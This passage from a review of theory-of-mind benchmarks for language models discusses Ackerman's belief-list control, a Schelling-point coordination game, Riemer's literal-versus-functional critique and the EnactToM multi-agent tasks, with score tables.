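Another experiment comes close to a test with oracle labels. Ackerman replaced the story with a correct list of what each player knew or believed, and kept the rules and payoffs the same. Ackerman tested only models that had already succeeded at least partly, and they had to act without written reasoning. The table shows their average scores in percent.

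| What the model has to judge | Story | List of what players know |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it has the information itself | 53.2 | 91.9 |
| Whether its teammate knows | 89.3 | 98.1 |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3 | 97.4 |
| Whether the player who needs help is a teammate or an opponent | 60.9 | 76.6 |
| Whether to lie to an opponent | 14.8 | 28.6 |

Once they had the list, the models usually acted correctly on what their teammate believed. Like the results with human-filtered stories in Wilf and colleagues' experiment, this indicates that most of the difficulty is in working out who knows what. But the list gives the models more help than a filter would, because it states the teammate's belief outright. The list helped much less with decisions that depended on the other player's aims.

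Filtering doesn't help with the first task in the table. The model's text already omits what happened while its character was outside, so there are no unseen events to delete. The model has to infer that something may have happened during that time, and no model did much better than chance at this without written reasoning.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two copies of a model try to choose the same word without communicating. They call the game a test of epistemic Schelling points. A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to pick it too. One copy might play a tailor and the other a surgeon, and both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other:

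- If each knows the other's job, both should choose "stitches", which suits a tailor and a surgeon.
- If only the tailor knows the other's job, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor can work this out.
- If neither knows the other's job, both should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word once in 16 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time in the first two conditions. Most of the other 13 models scored only 20 to 30 percent when one player lacked information. When neither player knew the other's job, nearly all the models failed with ordinary prompts. Asking them to consider what the other player knew raised most scores to between 10 and 30 percent.

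That prompt directs attention to the partner's knowledge, as PICTURE's does, but it doesn't isolate anything. A filter could have the tailor remove its own job from the description before predicting the surgeon's choice. This would address the models' common error of assuming that the other player shared their private information.

Rocca and colleagues describe the work as a pilot study, and its results call for some caution. Each model played only ten games per condition and prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best, had also written the scenarios. No people played the game, so "bicycle" may not be as natural a choice as the scoring assumes. The surgeon sees two words unrelated to surgery, "bicycle" and "fabric", and has to guess which one a stranger would choose.

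### Do belief questions measure the right thing?

Matthew Riemer and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken. According to Nickel and colleagues, Riemer's group objects that these benchmarks test only "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, and not "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to those predictions. In one of the group's examples, a model plays rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always plays rock. The model reliably predicts the opponent's next move but struggles to switch to paper.

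If this criticism is right, high scores on ToMi or Hi-ToM are weak evidence of how a model would treat a real partner. The criticism also applies to the filtering frameworks, since they usually output an answer to a question about someone's belief.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu et al., 2026) measures both abilities on the same tasks. Several agents share a simulated house, but each has private information, limited access to rooms and a limited number of messages. For instance, one agent may have to put a bowl on a table while another has to confirm that it is there. Afterwards, the researchers ask each agent what another agent knows or believes. The table shows, for four of the models, the percentage of tasks completed and the percentage of these questions answered correctly.

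| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions correct | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

None of the seven models tested completed any hard task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues had checked that agents could complete each task when given everyone's private information, so moving around the house wasn't the obstacle. They attribute 93 percent of the failures they examined to poor coordination, such as withholding information that a partner needed.

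The results on the hard tasks support Riemer and colleagues' argument. On the standard tasks, however, both Gemini models showed the opposite of the gap that the argument predicts, completing tasks more often than they answered questions correctly. The hard tasks came from a generator that received mostly examples that models had failed, which helps explain the very low completion rates. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how the researchers chose the tasks.

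The best reply to Riemer and colleagues comes from Ackerman's game, although Ackerman didn't design it for that purpose. Models that had a list of everyone's beliefs nearly always acted correctly on a teammate's true or false belief. The list shouldn't have helped much if models could predict beliefs but not act on them. On this reading of the result, questions about beliefs test a necessary part of acting well, and models that can reason in writing can supply the rest.

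Another of Ackerman's controls limits that reply. When asked directly what the teammate falsely believed was in the container, six models answered correctly 99.7 percent of the time without written reasoning. In the same kind of scenario, models often chose the wrong action. A nearly perfect score on a Sally-Anne question therefore did not ensure good decisions, as Riemer and colleagues would expect. Rocca and colleagues likewise found many games in which the models correctly tracked what both players knew but still chose different words.

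Ackerman's game also doesn't test whether a model adapts to its partner over time. Each scenario is a separate prompt, so the model never sees how another player responds to its choices. To find out whether isolating perception helps agents adapt, researchers would have to run the same agents over repeated rounds, with and without a perception filter, and score their actions.
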